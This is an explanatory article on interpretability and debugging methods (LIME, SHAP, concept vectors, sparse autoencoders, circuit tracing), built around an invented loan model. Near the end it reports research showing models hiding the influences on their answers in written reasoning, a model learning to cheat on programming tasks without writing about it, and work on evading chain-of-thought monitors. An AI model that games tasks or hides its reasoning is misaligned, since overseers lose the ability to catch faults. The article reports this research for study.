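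The engineer also has to choose σ, which sets the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose the network subtracts 0.9 for a flagged address only when income is below 1. A's income is 0.5, so a narrow neighbourhood contains only cases in which the flag counts, and LIME gives the flag a weight of −0.9, which describes its role in A's refusal. In a wide neighbourhood where half of the copies have incomes above 1, the weight is about −0.45, an average over people whom the network treats differently.

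Random sampling also causes variation, since each run makes different copies. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to this noise because distant copies have little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) challenges this view and demonstrates sources of uncertainty in LIME that users should not overlook. An engineer can easily check her own case by running LIME 20 times with different random copies and several values of σ. If the district is the largest factor in only 12 runs, she should not act on that result yet.

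The time needed to explain a prediction depends on the model. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining one prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes.

To improve coverage, LIME includes a procedure that picks a small set of cases for a person to inspect. It scores each feature's importance by its weight in the explanations of all cases. It then adds cases one by one, choosing whichever adds the greatest total importance from features not yet covered. Ten refusals chosen this way would be less likely to repeat the same explanation about debt. The procedure can only cover features that LIME found, so any mistake in the individual explanations also affects which cases it picks.

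### Shapley values: dividing the difference from a reference

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint cost or gain among the players. In an explanation, the features are the players, and they share the difference between the model's output for a case and its output for some reference. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

There are d features, S is any set of features that does not include i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The formula can be read as a procedure that starts with the reference applicant, switches the features to A's values one at a time in a random order, and records how much each switch changes the score. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature is switched, taken over all possible orders.

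For the original loan formula, take a reference applicant whose three inputs are all zero: average income, average debt and an unflagged address.

| Step | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant | 0.6 | |
| Income becomes 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| Debt becomes 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| District flag becomes 1 | −0.5 | −0.9 |

The three changes and the reference score of 0.6 add up to A's score of −0.5. The order doesn't matter here because the formula only adds its inputs.

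In a network, the order often matters. Suppose the network's score for an applicant is

0.6 + 0.8 × income − 1.2 × debt − 0.5 × flag − 0.8 × debt × flag

The last term penalises debt more heavily in flagged districts. A's score is still −0.5. If debt changes before the flag, debt lowers the score by 0.6 and the flag lowers it by 0.9. If the flag changes first, it lowers the score by 0.5 and debt lowers it by 1.0. The averages are −0.8 for debt and −0.7 for the flag. An engineer who saw only these averages would not know that part of each comes from the combination of debt and the flag, the part of the network she might most want to question.

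Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive feature attributions with three properties. The attributions must add up to the model's output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee the first or third property. Their SHAP method, which uses Shapley values, therefore has a stronger theoretical basis than LIME.

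The uniqueness proof does not define what it means for a feature to be absent. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that different definitions produce such different results that the proof loses its meaning. The problem occurs even in the simple formula, as A's case shows.

| Reference | Reference score | Income | Debt | District |
|---|---|---|---|---|
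| Average income and debt, unflagged address | 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Average of all applicants, a fifth of them flagged | 0.42 | +0.4 | −0.6 | −0.72 |
| Average income and debt, flagged address | −0.3 | +0.4 | −0.6 | 0 |

Every row adds up to −0.5 and is correct for its reference. But a lender that compared A with a typical applicant from a flagged district could report that the district contributed nothing. Anyone who publishes Shapley values should publish the reference with them.

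Another version removes a feature by averaging the model's output over cases in the data that share the remaining values. Sundararajan and Najmi found that this version can credit a feature that the model never uses. In their example, a model squares its second input and ignores its first. In a rare case where both inputs are 5, the output is 25, compared with an average of about 2.5. The method divides the difference of 22.5 equally between the two inputs, so the ignored one gets 11.25, because in those data a 5 in the first input always comes with a 5 in the second.

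They saw the same effect in a model that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten measurements of 442 patients. The model used only three of the measurements, yet the method gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. Suppose the lender's engineer removes the district flag and checks the new model this way. She might still find a non-zero attribution for district, because district is correlated with income and debt, and wrongly conclude that the model uses it. The version with a fixed reference suits her question better because it gives unused features an attribution of zero. However, like partial dependence plots, it can query the network about applicants unlike any in the data.

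*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus et al., 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value under identical conditions. No version was best on every measure. The versions that concentrated the attribution on few features were also more sensitive to small changes in the input.

Exact calculation soon becomes impossible because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. The loan model has 8 sets, while a model with 30 inputs has more than a billion. SHAP therefore samples some of the sets and estimates the rest with a weighted regression. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a second model to predict the attributions in a single pass, which is fast enough to check payments as they happen. The second model is also an approximation, so they compared its results with slower calculations and found that the top features were usually the same.

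### Concept activation vectors

LIME and Shapley values describe a model in terms of its inputs, but some of what it has learned may not correspond to any input. Stefanowski reports that networks trained on photographs of celebrities associated neckties with gender and consistently misclassified people wearing neckties as not smiling. Because no pixel represents "necktie", a map of influential pixels can show the right part of the picture, but a person still has to guess which property of that part the network responded to.

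Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues proposed concept activation vectors in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018) to test for a concept directly. To test for neckties, for example, an engineer collects pictures that contain them and random pictures that don't. She runs each picture through the network and records the activity of one layer as a long list of numbers. She then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of lists. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction that points from the random group to the necktie group.

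She then measures how the network's output for a class, such as "smiling", would change if the layer's activity a(x) moved slightly in that direction:

sensitivity(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

Here h is the part of the network that turns the layer's activity into the output, and its gradient ∇h measures how the output responds to a small change in each number in that activity. The final score is the share of pictures in the class with a positive sensitivity. If 15 of 100 smiling faces have a positive sensitivity to "necktie", the score is 0.15, so moving towards "necktie" usually lowers the output for "smiling".

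A linear classifier will find some direction even between two random groups of pictures. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with many random groups and keep only scores that differ reliably from chance. The result still depends on the examples. If most of the necktie pictures show men in offices, the direction may represent offices rather than neckties.

Researchers apply the same idea to language models. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation Meets Safety*, trace much of this work to the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents high-level concepts, such as factuality or harmfulness, as directions in its internal activity. A simple way to find the direction for factuality is to subtract the model's average activity on false statements from its average activity on true ones.

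Probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, can also mislead. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the objection that a probe may learn the task and so succeed even when the model doesn't encode the relevant information. A probe may also detect information that the model never uses. Kim and colleagues' sensitivity measure partly addresses this second problem because it depends on the network's output, not just on whether the probe succeeds.

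### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders let researchers search for the concepts a language model represents, rather than only test for ones they have already thought of. They are needed because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. This probably happens because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes a layer's activity x and rewrites it as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It then reconstructs the activity from those features:

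features: f = max(0, W × x + b)
reconstruction: x̂ = D × f + c
loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ

Each column of D has a length of 1 and is the direction of one feature. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the active features. For example, a layer with only two numbers might have activity (0.6, 0.8) on a legal text. The autoencoder could combine a feature in direction (1, 0) at strength 0.6 with one in direction (0, 1) at strength 0.8, or use a single feature in direction (0.6, 0.8) at strength 1. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the total strength is 1.4 for the first and 1.0 for the second, so training favours the single feature. People then read the texts that activate this feature most, and might label it "legal language".

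*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, including one for legal language and one for DNA sequences. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and extracted up to 34 million features. When the researchers set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to a very high value, the model's output described it as the bridge. An experiment like this is better evidence than a label because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

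Autoencoders do not capture all of a layer's activity. In Claude 3 Sonnet, their reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the layer studied. The feature labels are also guesses from examples, so a feature labelled "deception" may respond only to stories about deception. A larger autoencoder may split one feature into several, so there is no single correct list of a model's concepts to find.

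In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful requests. Linear probes did better, and the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The result suggests that an engineer who already knows which concept she is looking for should start with a probe. Sparse autoencoders may still be useful for discovering concepts, since a probe needs somebody to name the concept and supply examples.

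### Circuit tracing

*Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, aims to show how a language model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features does not show. The method replaces parts of the model with a more readable substitute built from sparse features, then graphs how those features influence one another on one prompt.

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one test, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model identified the state as an intermediate step and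 did not simply recall a link between Dallas and Austin.

Each graph covers only one prompt, and the substitute does not reproduce the original model exactly. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model attends to, without explaining why. The researchers reported that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published their successes in most detail, so the Dallas graph shows the method at its best. An engineer cannot use the method to show that a model never takes a particular route, because the route may appear only on prompts she did not trace, or in the part of the model's computation that the substitute misses.

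### Attributing a language model's output to its words

Other researchers have adapted the older attribution methods to language models. Most of these models contain an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight as the model processes the text. Palikhe and colleagues warn that relying on these weights alone to explain a model's output can mislead, and Lee and colleagues note that the weights don't account for other components that also shape the output.

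Changing or deleting words and observing the effect works with any model, but Lee and colleagues point out that it can take a lot of computation and create unnatural text. If a sentence is missing every third word, the model may produce an odd output because the input is unnatural, regardless of what the missing words meant. Gradient-based methods avoid deleting words, but they require access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial chatbot usually lack.

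### How researchers test fidelity

One common test of an explanation is to remove features in the order of importance it assigns them. If the explanation is right, the model's output should change quickly. The table shows this test on A, with each input replaced by the reference value of zero, first in the true order of importance and then in reverse.

| Inputs removed | True order: district, debt, income | Reverse order: income, debt, district |
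|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 (refused) | −0.5 (refused) |
| One | 0.4 (approved) | −0.9 (refused) |
| Two | 1.0 (approved) | −0.3 (refused) |
| Three | 0.6 (approved) | 0.6 (approved) |

The decision changes after one removal in the true order and after three in the reverse order. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues use a similar measure that tracks the model's uncertainty after each removal.

The test has the same weakness as deleting words, since the output may change only because the altered input is unusual. A test that removes inputs by setting them to zero can also favour attributions computed against a zero baseline.

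*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced a network, depend on what the network has learned. The researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroys what it has learned. A map that depends on the learning should then change completely. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM stayed much the same when the researchers randomised the higher layers. Those maps mainly traced edges in the picture, so they looked convincing whatever the network had learned.

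In a second test, the researchers trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels and checked whether the maps differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Both tests can reveal a bad method, but passing them is weak evidence that a method is good, because a map could change with the weights and still highlight the wrong parts of a picture.

The most direct way to test an explanation method is to apply it to a model whose workings are known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews, limiting each model to ten features for any one review. LIME recovered more than 90% of these features on average. A method that removed one feature at a time did much worse on decision trees, because changing a single word often has no effect on a tree's output.

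Finding the right features is easier than weighting them correctly, and a model with ten features is easier to explain than one with thousands. Stefanowski cites less favourable results from experiments by Guidotti, in which some explanation methods missed relevant features or weighted them wrongly, and methods that produce rules failed to recover all the features as their number grew. Ribeiro and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence about small models, but the fidelity of LIME on a large network remains uncertain.

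The lender's engineer can run this test by training a network to imitate the old loan formula. She can confirm that the network's scores match the formula's almost exactly across realistic applications, then check whether her explanation method returns +0.4, −0.6 and −0.9 for A. If the method returns different values, she has no reason to trust it on the real network.

### Why human approval is no substitute

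Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, argues against relying on people's judgements of whether an explanation is good, although collecting them would be easier than any of these tests. She distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful to the model as their form allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some fidelity to suit the user. People tend to understand and trust what matches their expectations. If a user's expectations are wrong, an evaluation based on approval will favour explanations that contain the same mistake.

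Herman expects publication to push the field gradually further towards explanations that please people, because researchers publish the methods that score best with people and others build on those methods. She suggests working in two steps. Researchers first produce the most faithful explanation possible, such as a decision tree 40 levels deep, which they can evaluate with computed measures. They then simplify it for its readers, for instance by cutting the tree to ten levels, and can measure how much fidelity is lost.

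Her paper presents an argument without an experiment, but some later results fit it. Stefanowski describes a survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations of how a network recognised animals. Their choices correlated strongly with the body parts they had earlier named as important, such as an elephant's trunk or a tiger's stripes. The survey did not test whether the network used those parts, so people could have chosen the same pictures even if it had relied on the grass around the animals.

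Human judgement of an explanation is more useful when the judges know the right answer. Mohseni and colleagues describe how Lundberg and Lee compared SHAP with explanations from humans who understood the model. Such people can work out the correct attribution for a very small model, so their agreement is evidence that an explanation is correct as well as appealing, but nobody can do this for a network with millions of parameters.

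Good computed scores do not guarantee a useful explanation. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who were shown explanations based on different versions of the Shapley value. Standard measures of faithfulness and sparsity did not predict which explanations people found clear. Explanations consistently made reviewers more confident, but no version made their decisions more accurate. Besides the computed tests an engineer needs to check whether an explanation is true, a lender therefore needs a separate test of whether it helps people decide.

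### Whether written reasoning reflects the computation

Many current language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The model produces this text in the same way as any other text, so it needs a fidelity test too, even though it is much easier to read than a circuit graph and seems to answer the engineer's question directly.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning reflects what influences their answers. They gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A, then asked a new question. The models chose option A more often, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern, and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

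Newer models trained specifically to reason did better, but still left out a lot. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and selected the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for later ones. Researchers can still test later models in the same way, because they know that the hint changed the answer and can check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

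Circuit tracing gives a second way to check a model's explanation of its own reasoning. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, its graph showed two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It probably learned that description from text written by people, separately from its method of adding.

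A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to complete the task. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that on hard enough tasks, a model has to use the text as working memory. It can add 36 and 59 without writing anything down, but it has to write out a long plan. The reasoning may then show the main steps, even if it omits an influence such as a hint.

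Training can destroy this advantage. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat on programming tasks, the model learned to cheat without writing about it. Engineers who rely on a model's written reasoning to find faults therefore have a reason not to train the model to make that reasoning look better.

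## Model debugging: from an explanation to a repair

A faithful attribution shows the lender's engineer that the district flag lowered A's score by 0.9. It doesn't show whether that weight came from real defaults, faulty records or the flag acting as a hidden proxy for something else. Model debugging means finding the cause, then repairing the model, its training data or its training process.

### The debugging loop

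Debugging usually starts when someone notices a failure. Suppose several customers in flagged districts complain that their files show a default on loans they repaid in full. The engineer suspects that the lender has marked many repaid loans as defaults, and that training on these records led the model to penalise the districts.

She can work out what this hypothesis predicts. She trained the formula on past repayments, so its probability for a past borrower estimates the chance that the borrower repaid. With average income and debt, a borrower in a flagged district scores 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, a probability of 0.43. If the correct weight were only −0.1, the probability would be 0.62. Among 1,000 such borrowers, the records would then show about 574 defaults when only about 378 happened, so about a third of the recorded defaults would be wrong. (Real lenders see far fewer defaults, but the invented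 formula keeps the arithmetic short.)

To locate the fault, she draws a random sample of 100 recorded defaults from flagged districts and compares them with the payment ledger. Suppose she finds that 34 of these borrowers had repaid, almost all from one branch whose software recorded early repayments as defaults. A second sample of 100, from other districts, contains hardly any errors. If only three borrowers in the first sample had repaid, wrongly recorded defaults could not explain most of the weight.

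She corrects every affected record and retrains the model. The district weight moves from −0.9 to −0.1, and the other weights stay the same. A now scores 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.3, which gives a probability of 0.57, and the lender approves the loan.

A's approval is weak evidence that the repair worked, because any change that raised scores enough would also have led to A's approval. The engineer has to retest the model on borrowers she did not use in training, and take their outcomes from the ledger. The lender's old test records contain the same wrong marks as the training data and would mislead her about the average borrower in a flagged district.

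| Prediction for this borrower | Correct according to the old records | Correct according to the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Old model: default | 57% | 38% |
| Repaired model: repayment | 43% | 62% |

On the old records, the repair seems to make the model worse. Ribeiro and colleagues saw a similar reversal with real data. They trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, in a collection where message headers and authors' names often reveal the topic. They then trained a second version with many of these clues removed. On test posts from the same collection, the original was 94.0% accurate and the cleaned version 88.6%. On 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects, the original was 57.3% accurate and the cleaned version 69.0%.

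### What a debugger needs from an explanation

An applicant who understands a refusal has got what the explanation was for. An engineer who understands it may still have no idea what to change. Debugging therefore adds three requirements:

- **The explanation must differ between a faulty model and a sound one.** The attribution of −0.9 fails here, because it would be equally correct if the default records were accurate.
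- **It must point to a cause that somebody can change.** "District" is an input, and deleting it would leave the wrong default marks in the data. A list of suspicious loan records gives the engineer something to correct.
- **It must allow a test before and after the repair.** If wrong marks caused the weight, the district's contribution to A's score should shrink after she corrects them. A vague account such as "the applicant's circumstances suggest a higher risk" would fit either version of the model.

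Besides meeting these requirements, an explanation must be faithful to the model. An unfaithful one could change after a repair for reasons unrelated to the model.

### A wrong label or a proxy?

The flag might instead have been a proxy for a protected trait, such as ethnicity, that the lender must not use. Retraining can distinguish this cause from wrong labels, but A's attribution cannot.

The engineer starts by correcting the labels. If the weight falls towards zero, as it did here, wrong labels produced most of it. If it stays near −0.9, she adds the protected trait to a copy of the model that she uses only for testing. If the flag's weight then falls towards zero and the trait gets a large weight, the flag was a proxy for the trait. If the flag keeps its weight, the district carries information about something else, such as the closure of a large local employer.

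She has to correct the records before she adds the trait. Suppose the branch's faulty software mostly affected customers of one ethnic group. If she added the trait first, much of the flag's weight would shift to the trait, and she would mistake a recording error for a proxy. Both faults can occur together, so she should also run the second test on the remaining −0.1. For that she needs data on the trait, which the lender may not hold.

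### Faults that researchers found by looking

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) gave an early example of a repair that began with a visualisation. It examined the design of a network that had won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. The network's first layer slides small filters across a photograph, and the number of pixels a filter moves at each step is called the stride.

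The pictures showed that the first-layer filters responded to very fine and very coarse patterns but to little in between, and that the large stride had caused artefacts in the second layer. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters from 11 × 11 pixels to 7 × 7 and the stride from 4 to 2. New pictures of both layers looked cleaner, and the error rate fell.

| Measure on the validation images | Their copy of the original | Revised network |
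|---|---|---|
| First guess wrong | 40.5% | 38.4% |
| Right answer not among the first five guesses | 18.1% | 16.5% |

This case meets all three requirements, since the pictures led the researchers to settings they could change and then compare. But the revised network also had denser connections in three middle layers, so the table does not show how much of the gain came from fixing the faults seen in the pictures. No one tested whether engineers without the pictures would have found the same settings by trial and error.

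Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across photographs and recorded how the network's output changed. When the square covered a dog's face but not the ball in the same picture, the answer changed from "pomeranian" to "tennis ball". Tests like this can show whether a network uses the object or its surroundings.

A model that uses the surroundings can give correct answers for the wrong reason. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the usual name for this fault to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. Hans was reading his questioners' faces, and could not answer when he could not see them. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied the name to machine learning models in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Later researchers cite their work as evidence that explanations can expose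 a model's reliance on an irrelevant cue.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, from the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. Eight were correct, but the classifier labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which marked the patches that had influenced each prediction.

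| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations made the snow cue much easier to see. But nearly half the students had already thought of snow before seeing the explanations, and no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without them. The students also never used explanations to judge a good classifier, so the experiment does not show whether LIME would have made them distrust a good model too.

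### Planting faults in data, models and inputs

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested the first requirement directly. They sorted faults by whether they enter through the training data, the model's parameters or the inputs at the time of use. They then planted four faults in image classifiers and examined the results of up to 15 attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP. The loan examples here are invented.

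| Fault | In the loan model | In the experiment | What the attribution maps showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant cue in the training data | One branch's form number goes with default | All birds on sky, all dogs on bamboo forest | Highlighted the background |
| Wrong labels in the training data | Repaid loans marked as defaults | 10% of labels swapped | Looked much as they did with correct labels |
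| Damaged parameters | A program error overwrites trained weights | Random weights, from the top layer down | Changed with some methods, barely with others |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Incomes arrive in cents instead of euros | Pictures of clothing given to models trained on other images | Often looked similar to maps from the right model |

The background fault was easy to detect with these methods. The classifier trained on sky and bamboo backgrounds was 97% accurate on backgrounds with no animal in them, so it had certainly learned the cue, and the maps placed much of their weight on the background.

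Wrong labels were much harder to detect. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of the same training picture from two models, one that had learned the correct label for it and one that had learned a wrong label. On a scale where 1 means identical images, the similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. An engineer looking at such maps would probably not notice anything wrong. The lender's engineer had the same problem, since she found the faulty records only by consulting the ledger.

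The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog breed classifiers, and to rate how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With the three attribution methods in the study, median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for the sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for the model that relied on backgrounds. Some participants still recommended the latter, even though most said that the maps highlighted unexpected places.

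Participants rejected the model with wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but they relied mainly on its predictions. Anyone who recognises a breed can see that a prediction is wrong without a map. An engineer cannot tell from a loan application whether the person will repay, so she would be less able to judge a model by its predictions. Adebayo and colleagues also caution that people might use explanations more in tasks they know less about.

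### Tracing a fault to its training records

Some methods explain an output by the training examples that shaped it. These suit the lender's fault better because a record is something the engineer can correct. For the loan formula, she can calculate how much one record pushes A's score in a single training step:

change in A's score = step size × (y − p) × (x · a)

The value y is 1 if the record shows a repaid loan and 0 if it shows a default, and p is the model's probability for that borrower. The list x starts with a 1 for the formula's constant, followed by the borrower's inputs, and a is the same list for A, which is (1, 0.5, 0.5, 1). The product x · a multiplies the matching entries and adds the results, so it is larger for borrowers who resemble A.

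| Record of a borrower with average income and debt | y − p | x · a | Change in A's score, step size 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged district, marked as default | −0.43 | 2 | −0.0085 |
| Flagged district, marked as repaid | +0.57 | 2 | +0.0115 |
| Unflagged district, marked as default | −0.65 | 1 | −0.0065 |

If the engineer ranks the records this way, defaults in flagged districts appear above similar defaults elsewhere. That gives her a list to check, but a false default lowers A's score exactly as much as a true one, so she still needs the ledger to tell them apart.

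One way to trace an output to training records is to compare their gradients, which measure how each would change the model's parameters. Lee and colleagues describe several methods that extend this idea to language models, but note that these methods are poor at estimating what would happen if a record were missing. Influence functions estimate this more directly, but they rely on mathematical assumptions that large language models rarely satisfy. Data Shapley values, which credit each record with its share of the result, require so much computation that researchers have so far applied them only to smaller models. Outside auditors also usually cannot see a commercial model's training data.

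A good test of such a method covers both finding errors and repairing the model. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes an experiment in which Koh and Liang swapped 10% of the training labels and showed that influence functions can help find the altered ones. The paper proposes measuring a method's usefulness by how many of the planted errors it uncovers and how much correcting those errors improves the model.

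### Faults that nobody suspects

In the husky experiment, the students could see and name the snow in the test photographs. A fault that the engineer has not thought of is a harder case. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this case using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs.

The researchers added a cue to one class of training pictures. The cue was a striped pattern, a blurred background or, in one case, a hospital's tag on X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the cue to pictures the model had assigned to another class moved more than 85% of them into the class that had the cue in training. They counted a model as sound only if that share was below 10% for every cue.

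Attribution maps usually highlighted the tag when the picture contained it, and they tended to do so even when the model was sound and did not use it. An engineer relying on these maps could therefore reject a good model. Concept activation vectors produced fewer false alarms and could reveal reliance on the tag or the stripes, but only if somebody thought to test for those features. Neither kind of method worked well on the blur.

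On X-rays without the tag, maps from the faulty and sound models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four attribution methods tested. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such maps would not reveal the fault, although these scores indicate weak similarity by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. The stronger argument for their conclusion is that an engineer normally has only one model and does not know what its maps would look like without the fault.

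They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Only some participants learned beforehand which cues a model might be using. The table gives the median recommendation, on the same scale from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Not told, sound model | Not told, faulty model | Told, sound model | Told, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
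| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who knew the possible cues and used concept activation rejected the faulty model. When people didn't know the cues, the explanations lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. With the training pictures, the rating was 3 in every condition, so they may have made people more doubtful without helping them tell a faulty model from a sound one.

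Success on known faults is therefore a poor guide to success on unknown ones. Someone who suspects the tag knows which pictures to examine, where to look and which concept to test. Suppose the tag appears on one X-ray in 200, and an engineer who doesn't suspect it inspects 20 maps at random. Her chance of seeing at least one tagged X-ray is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%. For a 95% chance, she would have to inspect about 600 maps, and she would still have to realise that the tag was the problem. Tests with planted faults also include only faults that researchers could imagine.

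Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations may contain more information than people can see. For each of three cues, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on images including simple drawn shapes. They explained predictions from 70 models of each kind and trained a classifier to tell from an explanation whether its model was faulty. They tested the classifier on explanations from the remaining 30 models of each kind, where guessing would be right half the time.

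On the drawn shapes, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time using attribution maps and 80% to 89% of the time using influential training examples. With influential examples, it stayed well above chance even on pictures that didn't contain the cue and weren't from the affected class.

This weakens the claim that the explanations are uninformative, but it does not solve the engineer's problem. The classifier learned from many models with the same kind of fault, which researchers had already labelled as faulty. If the lender's engineer had 70 such models, the fault would no longer be unknown. The result is more encouraging for a company that trains many versions of a model and wants to catch a fault it has seen before.

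### Repairing language models without a diagnosis

Language models have behavioural faults, such as agreeing with a user's false belief (sycophancy) or complying with a disguised harmful request (a jailbreak). Researchers already have tests for many of these. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten such failures in small open models in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

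Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel on one failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper about it. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the result on three to five tests of the failure. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

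The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model improves from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test with a maximum of 1, it has achieved a 0.5 share of the possible improvement. The researchers combined the shares from different tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares and takes the nth root. Three shares of 0.5 give 0.5, but shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 give 0, even though both sets have the same ordinary average. An agent therefore could not succeed by improving on some tests and ignoring another. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

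For all ten failures, the agents' best method also improved the model on a test the agents never saw. The selected methods still helped on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. As a further check, the researchers used simulated conversations, and the methods reduced the failures in almost all of them. When agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over, so it matters that the tests come from different sources.

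Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with AI safety experience, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven. Each person proposed a method without seeing any results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of the agents' lead will be luck.

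The agents could repair a model without first explaining why it failed, by trying one method after another and checking the scores. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Interpretability research still contributed to some repairs. For jailbreaks, the agents combined further training with edits to a direction in the model's internal activity that earlier researchers had linked to refusal.

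A team with good tests for a failure may therefore not need an explanation to repair it. But the tests have to exist first, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is new or too rare for anyone to have built a test. The X-ray experiments had the same division between known and unknown faults.

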